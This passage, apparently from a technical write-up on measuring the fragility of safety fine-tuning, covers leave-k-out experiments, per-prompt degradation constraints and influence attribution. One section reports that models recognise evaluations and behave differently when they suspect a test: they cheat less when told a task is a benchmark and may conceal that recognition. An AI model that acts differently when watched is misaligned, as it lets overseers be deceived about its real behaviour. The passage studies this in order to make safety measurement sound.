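| 100 top-ranked examples removed | 6.6% | 3.6 points (2.5 to 4.7) |
| 100 random examples removed | 3.2% | 0.2 points (−0.9 to 1.3) |
| 100 bottom-ranked examples removed | 2.6% | −0.4 points (−1.5 to 0.7) |
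| 10 harmful answers added | 6.4% | 3.4 points (2.3 to 4.5) |
| Later fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | 21.0% | 18.0 points (13.7 to 22.3) |

The intervals come from the differences between models with the same seed. These differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in every row except the last, where it is 6 points. With seven 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value could be as high as 35%, so the developer should name the main comparison in advance or use wider intervals.

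The experiment requires 70 full training runs, ten short ones and 800,000 graded answers, in addition to the ranking. The developer could report the result like this:

Removing 100 of the 20,000 fine-tuning examples (0.5%), chosen by influence, raised the average rate of harmful answers from 3.0% to 6.6%. This rise of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 4.7, ten seeds) exceeded the 2-point limit. Removing 100 similar examples chosen at random did not raise the rate by more than the limit. Removing the ten top-ranked examples also kept the change within the limit, but removing a different ten might not. The result for removing 30 examples was inconclusive. Adding ten harmful answers raised the rate by more than the limit, as did fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The effects of single examples were not measurable.

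Dividing 3.6 points by 100 examples gives an average effect of 0.036 points per example. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 17,400 runs per arm.

The developer should also report "not measurable" when an interval includes both zero and the threshold, because the data are then consistent with both no effect and an unacceptable one. A finding of no important effect requires the whole interval to lie within the acceptable range. If removing the top-ranked examples does no more damage than removing random ones, the developer can report the effect of random removal but should call the worst case unmeasured.

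### Damage to individual prompts

An average can stay almost constant while a few prompts become much more dangerous. Entesari and Fazlyab address this by limiting the share of safety examples on which a model gets worse by more than a set amount. For a prompt *xᵢ* with a safe answer *yᵢ*, they define the degradation as

dᵢ = log p_before(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_after(yᵢ | xᵢ).

With a threshold τ and a tolerated share α, they require

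(number of examples with dᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α.

They call this a chance constraint. In their main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the examples. A limit on the average degradation would not ensure this. If the average is 0.05, as many as 49% of the examples can have a degradation just above 0.1 while the rest have none. That is almost ten times the share the constraint allows.

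A count is not differentiable, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's contribution to it with max(0, 1 + β(dᵢ − τ)), which is never smaller. They set β to 10, which simplifies the expression to 10 × max(0, dᵢ), so in practice they keep the average of max(0, dᵢ) below 0.005. This guarantees the 5% condition on the examples it covers and prevents improvements on some prompts from offsetting damage to others. But many slight declines have the same effect on the average as one severe decline of the same total size, so the constraint does not single out the worst cases.

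A limit on the probability of a fixed safe answer is still a limit on loss. To measure behavior, Entesari and Fazlyab had each model answer 700 other harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. They report the share of answers above 0.4 and several quantiles of the probabilities, which can move in opposite directions. The initial safety training lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's share of harmful answers from 43% to 35%, but the 90th percentile rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper quantiles were too close to 1 under every defense to distinguish the defenses, so the main results use the median.

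Measuring only the change from a starting model can also make a poor result look good. The initial safety training raised Llama's share of harmful answers from 55% to 79%. After the poisoned sentiment training, the share was 91% without a defense and 78% with the chance constraint. The constraint kept the share near its starting level, but most answers were still harmful.

A developer can measure the tail in a leave-k-out experiment by estimating each prompt's rate of harmful answers before and after the removal. The developer then counts the prompts whose rate rises by more than, say, 10 points. Sampling noise inflates this count. Suppose every prompt's true rate is 5% in both models, and each model gives 20 answers to each prompt. The measured rate will then rise by more than 10 points on about 3.4% of the prompts, or 17 out of 500. Pooling the answers of ten models per arm nearly eliminates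 this error. The developer should also make the same count for two sets of models trained on identical data, because changing the random seed can change the rate on individual prompts.

Rare bad training runs form a second tail, and few developers will train enough models to see it. If none of ten models is dangerous, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of runs would produce a dangerous one. Software from Mlodozeniec and colleagues can help choose which removals to test. It updates the derivative for a chosen example alongside the model's parameters, so the memory it needs does not grow with the length of training. A developer can shift each trained model according to its derivative to predict which removals would make results vary more between runs, then retrain to check the most worrying ones.

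### Models that suspect a test

All of these measurements rely on the doubtful assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognize a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behavior in response.

Models vary in how much their behavior changes when they suspect they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports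 that reducing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior.

By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. What a model infers about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it detects that it is being tested.

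A change in the training data can distort a fragility measurement by altering how often the model classifies a prompt as a likely test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time when it classifies a prompt this way and 10% of the time when it does not. If it classifies 90% of prompts as likely tests, the measured rate of harmful answers is 1.9%. If removing some training examples lowers that share to 60%, the measured rate rises to 4.6%, even though the 1% and 10% rates have not changed.

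The error can also hide real damage. Suppose the removal instead doubles the rate of harmful answers to 20% when the model does not suspect a test, but raises the share of cases in which it does suspect one to 95%. The measured rate is then 1.95%, almost the same as before. Running more seeds would not reveal the problem, because every run uses the same test.

A developer should therefore measure suspicion in every arm. The model's written reasoning can provide evidence of suspicion, but it may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognize a test. The developer can also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.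 *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. However, a probe may respond to the style of a prompt rather than to suspicion, and the developer would have to check that it still works after retraining.

The developer can also run every arm with and without a statement of what the test measures. If the difference in results between the full and reduced data depends heavily on that statement, it reflects the test as well as the training data, and "not measurable" may be the right verdict.

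More realistic prompts are another remedy. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on recent conversations from real use. This method's estimates of test awareness were much closer to production levels than those from traditional evaluations. Refusals are harder to measure this way because ordinary users seldom make harmful requests. If one conversation in a thousand contains such a request, a developer would need half a million conversations to find 500.

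### Who holds the data and checkpoints

A developer that trained a model usually has everything the protocol needs. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can test how its own data affects refusals, but it cannot remove examples from the original safety training if the developer has not published them. An outside evaluator who has only the final weights can compute VISAGE or test later fine-tuning, but one who has access only to the model's answers can do neither.

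Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release. It argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The argument rests mainly on risks that arise earlier in development and on the companies' own safety procedures. Measuring fragility is another reason for this access. To test the effect of removing safety examples, an evaluator needs the dataset, the checkpoint from before safety training, the training recipe and enough computing power for dozens of training runs.

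In a less demanding arrangement, the evaluator would choose which training examples to remove and keep the test prompts secret, while the developer would do the retraining. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer removed those examples and reported every run.

Realistic prompts raise a similar problem because, as OpenAI notes, labs usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers. Conversations from public datasets may be an adequate substitute. The work on simulating deployment found that they still gave useful information about how often models misbehave in production.

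### Judging attribution by its use in decisions

Even a developer with full access has to decide whether attribution is worth the resources it requires. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about training data than simpler methods with the same total budget. That budget includes the computation for scoring examples and trial runs, and the simpler methods may use the same amount for more training or experiments.

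The IF-Guide work on toxicity shows why a plausible influence ranking needs to be tested by intervening on the training data. In a model with 160 million parameters, removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced toxicity by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%. These failed removals exposed a problem with the document scores, which had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalized only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

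The same standard applies to the protocol's ranking step. If removing 100 refusals found by keyword search did as much damage as removing those chosen by influence ranking, the developer could skip the ranking and use the 15 to 25 runs saved for more seeds. If removing the influence-ranked group did more damage, the ranking would help the developer decide which refusals to check by hand and where to add backup examples.

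It fits the final measurement less well. A developer may need to know that losing 100 examples would double the rate of harmful answers, even if a keyword search is the better way to find those examples. Matlin and colleagues also write about choosing pretraining data, where the aim is usually a more capable model, and they propose the equal-budget comparison but don't run it.
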